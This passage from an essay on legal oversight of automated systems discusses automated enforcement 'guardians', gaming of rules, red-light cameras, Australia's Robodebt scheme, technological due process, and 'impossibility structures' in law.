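Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU has required such tests for new models since 2017. At first, the EU allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. Road testing is therefore a compromise too, but it comes much closer to the purpose of the rule.

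A firm can defeat the purpose of a rule without intending to cheat. Suppose a regulator tries to reduce crashes by limiting how often an automated car may brake hard. A manufacturer could comply by adding a delay before the car brakes. The guardian would record fewer hard stops, but the car would be more dangerous in a real emergency. Uber's test car in Tempe had such a delay, though for a different reason.

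Regulators can lose sight of a rule's purpose too. Hartzog and colleagues note that Philadelphia's red-light cameras brought in $17 million in fines in 2013, and they cite an article that accuses US states of endangering drivers by manipulating yellow-light times for revenue. A shorter yellow light catches more drivers, so a city that judged its cameras by the number of tickets would think they were working better. Automation can also affect which policies officials choose. Citron quotes a legal services specialist who said that technical staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of welfare policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

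The regulator therefore needs a measurement that the firm does not control and the guardian does not use. For the car, the regulator could compare injuries per million miles before and after the limit on hard braking took effect. Severe injuries are too rare to give a quick answer, so it could also inspect a random sample of recorded journeys for late braking, and ask people who were in the car's path whether the car put them at risk.

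### Enforcing every rule every time

In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni write that "civil societies do not seek full law enforcement". They argue that most people break some law at some point, perhaps by smoking a joint or failing to pay tax on a large gift, and that few would escape if the authorities punished every offence. They are discussing surveillance, and worry that smart devices will let the police search everyone's life for minor crimes. They do not apply the remark to the guardian in a self-driving car, which they want to check the speed limit constantly.

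Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, which detects a possible offence; analysis, which determines guilt; and action, which imposes the penalty. Their general principle is that a government that automates one stage should deliberately keep or add human judgement and delay at another. For example, a city that uses cameras to detect speeding could have an officer review every case, or let drivers appeal to a person. Iowa City went further and prohibited automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer witnessed the offence and issued the ticket in person.

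They give several reasons for wanting this inefficiency. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that police would catch only some offenders. In their speeding experiment, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in one hour, on a route that had at most two police cars and often none. Officers can also excuse a driver who is taking someone to hospital. And societies sometimes improve because people break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King and Gandhi did.

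Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that inefficient enforcement has a serious drawback. When police choose whom to stop, they may choose by race. Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar they quote, argues that widespread automated traffic enforcement could dramatically change policing, because officers often use minor traffic offences as a pretext to look for other crimes. A camera that tickets every speeding car treats every speeding driver the same, although a city can still put more cameras in some neighbourhoods than in others.

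The case for leniency changes when a guardian enforces the rule on a machine.

| Reason for leniency | Empty delivery van | Car with a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties assume that police catch few offenders | Weak, because a guardian can prevent the offence and no penalty is needed | Weak, for the same reason |
| An emergency may justify a breach | Sometimes, for example to clear the way for an ambulance | Strong, because the passenger may be ill or in danger |
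| Constant monitoring invades privacy | Weak, unless the van's cameras record people in the street | Strong, because the log shows where the passenger went |
| People should be able to disobey an unjust law | None, because a van has no conscience | Strong in rare cases, such as a ban on travelling to a protest |

The objection mostly fails for the empty van, which gains nothing from being allowed to speed, while its owner would gain only a faster delivery at other people's risk. A practical difficulty is that a van that never exceeds the limit may obstruct human drivers who habitually do. The Etzionis mention a Google self-driving car that a California policeman stopped for travelling too slowly. This problem arises because two groups of drivers follow different rules on the same road, and a regulator could address it by changing the limit or enforcing it more consistently against people.

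The objection is much stronger when a user suffers the consequences. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to pay her rent on the last permitted day, and the guardian blocks the payment because her landlord's new account resembles one used for fraud. Although the guardian has restrained only a program, the woman may owe a late fee or lose her home. A bank employee might have phoned the landlord to check the account. The guardian's designers need to provide an equivalent, such as an employee who can release the payment that day.

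Enforcing rules at random would be a poor way to protect users from overly strict enforcement. A guardian that checked only half of all payments would help some users by luck and let half the frauds through. Hartzog and colleagues note that any automated system raises the question of how many violations to forgive or ignore. A regulator can answer that question by publishing a tolerance, such as 5 km/h above the limit for 20 seconds, and a list of emergencies that justify more. Everyone would then get the same leniency, which police discretion does not guarantee.

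### The Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when people cannot effectively contest an automated rule. It looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Like a guardian, it compared people's conduct with a calculated limit and acted on the result. It was not itself a guardian, because it examined past payments and demanded money back instead of stopping an action.

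The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system used income averaging, which spread the annual income on a person's tax return evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging his annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights would assign him A$1,000 in each, including those when he earned nothing. The system would then calculate that he had failed to report A$13,000 and been overpaid. The arithmetic would be correct, but his entitlement depended on what he earned in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show.

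The man could answer the notice with payslips, if he still had them. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Markers on the scheme were supposed to protect vulnerable people, but staff applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed.

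Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government actually took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Its 2020 settlement with the victims came to A$1.2 billion.

Some people contested their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia reports numerous decisions in which a tribunal rejected income averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept applying the same calculation to everyone else. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept relying solely on averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. The Commission later called it "a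 crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

Human officials also apply unlawful rules, and a manual scheme could have used income averaging. Automation made it easy to send hundreds of thousands of notices, and it removed the employee who might have noticed that a particular man was unemployed for half the year. Automation also made the error easier to fix, but the government failed to use this advantage. Correcting one calculation would have corrected every future notice, whereas retraining thousands of officials would have taken much longer.

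Similar failures have occurred outside Australia. *The Automated State* (2024), a law review article, cites failures in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut people's health care, in Michigan's unemployment system, and in the Netherlands, where the government resigned in 2021 over a child benefits scandal.

### Technological due process

In US law, due process requires a government agency to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something important, such as a benefit. Citron argues that an automated system cannot properly meet either requirement if nobody can reconstruct its decisions. After Colorado introduced a new benefits system in 2004, the state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% to 7.4% within a year, compared with a national rate of about 5.5%. The system kept no audit trail, so people who lost benefits could not readily tell whether it had used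 the wrong facts or the wrong rule.

Her first remedy is an audit trail that records the facts and the actual rule behind every small decision the system makes. She also recommends that agencies publish the source code and test the software on difficult cases designed by independent experts, both before launch and whenever policy changes. In her view, they should not automate decisions that require discretion, such as those where the law lets people plead circumstances that software cannot anticipate. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), written more than a decade after these problems came to light, also lists missing audit trails among the reasons people found automated decisions hard to challenge.

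Citron also wants courts to count a safeguard's future benefits, including those to other people, when they decide what sort of hearing a person should get. Under a test from the 1976 case Mathews v. Eldridge, a court weighs the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine an agency's code, and the claimant has lost $2,000 in benefits. The examination would not be worthwhile for that case alone, but if it revealed a fault that had cost 1,000 other people the same amount, it would recover about $2 million and prevent further losses.

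If a bank's customer proves that a guardian wrongly blocked a payment, the bank should release the payment, search the log for other payments that the same rule blocked, and correct the rule. Under Robodebt, people could get individual debts overturned at a tribunal, but their successful appeals did not change how debts were calculated. A regulator could require an operator to suspend a rule automatically after a certain number of successful appeals against it, unless suspending it would be dangerous.

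Some protections for people do not apply to machines. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* examines automated decisions in light of the human rights to social security and a fair trial. A trading program has no such rights, and nobody needs to warn it or hear its side before blocking an order. An AI agent may need an error message so that it can try a lawful alternative, but this is an engineering requirement rather than a matter of fairness.

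People affected by an autonomous system still need protection, and they may not be its operators. When a guardian reverses a lending program's decision, the applicant should be told which rule applied and how to challenge the outcome. The lender should also get a hearing if the regulator plans to fine it or withdraw its licence. In an emergency, notice and a hearing have to come afterwards, so a car should keep the records a passenger would need to prove that it braked wrongly.

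### Rules that make a breach impossible

A driver can disobey a speed limit on a road sign, but not if the car physically cannot exceed it. Hartzog and colleagues call such devices "impossibility structures", a term they take from the legal scholar Michael Rich. Rich considered drunk driving the easiest case for such a device, because a car could measure the driver's blood alcohol and the harm it would prevent is severe. He thought even this device would raise complicated constitutional and policy questions. Legal theorists disagree about whether a rule enforced this way still works as law.

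Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, uses the term "technological management" for controlling what people can do, rather than telling them what they ought to do, as law normally does. He worries that people who cannot do wrong lose the opportunity to do right for good reasons, an opportunity he thinks a moral community depends on. He does not reject technological management altogether, but he wants societies to decide openly where they will allow it, and lawyers to extend the rule of law to cover it.

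Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher, separates technology that influences behaviour, such as a car that warns a tired driver, from technology that leaves no alternative, such as a car that will not start if the driver is tired. She points out that law also contains rules that nobody can break in the ordinary sense. A couple who ignore the legal formalities of marriage commit no offence, but they are not married. She thinks it matters more whether a democratic process chose the rule and whether people can contest it in court. She calls technology that meets these conditions "legal protection by design".

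Karen Yeung, who studies regulation and technology, emphasises the loss of discretion. When regulators build a standard into a device, it takes effect automatically, and no official can decide against applying it when that would be pointless or unjust. A speed bump slows an ambulance as well as a reckless driver. Mistakes in the standard therefore do more harm than they would in a statute that police and courts apply with some judgement.

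Brownsword's worry barely applies to an empty delivery van or a trading program, which make no moral choices. Their owners still make a moral choice when they decide whether to obey the law that requires them to install and maintain a guardian. But if guardians stopped every AI agent from breaking the law, the people who instruct them would gradually lose some of their own freedom to disobey. A journalist's agent, for example, might be unable to publish a document that a court had wrongly ordered her to keep secret. She could still publish it herself, as long as ordinary tools without guardians remained available.

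Hildebrandt's conditions and Yeung's concern apply to every guardian. A public authority must choose the limit, and a court must be able to set it aside. The specification is only one interpretation of the law, so when the two conflict, the law should prevail and the operator should have to change the code.
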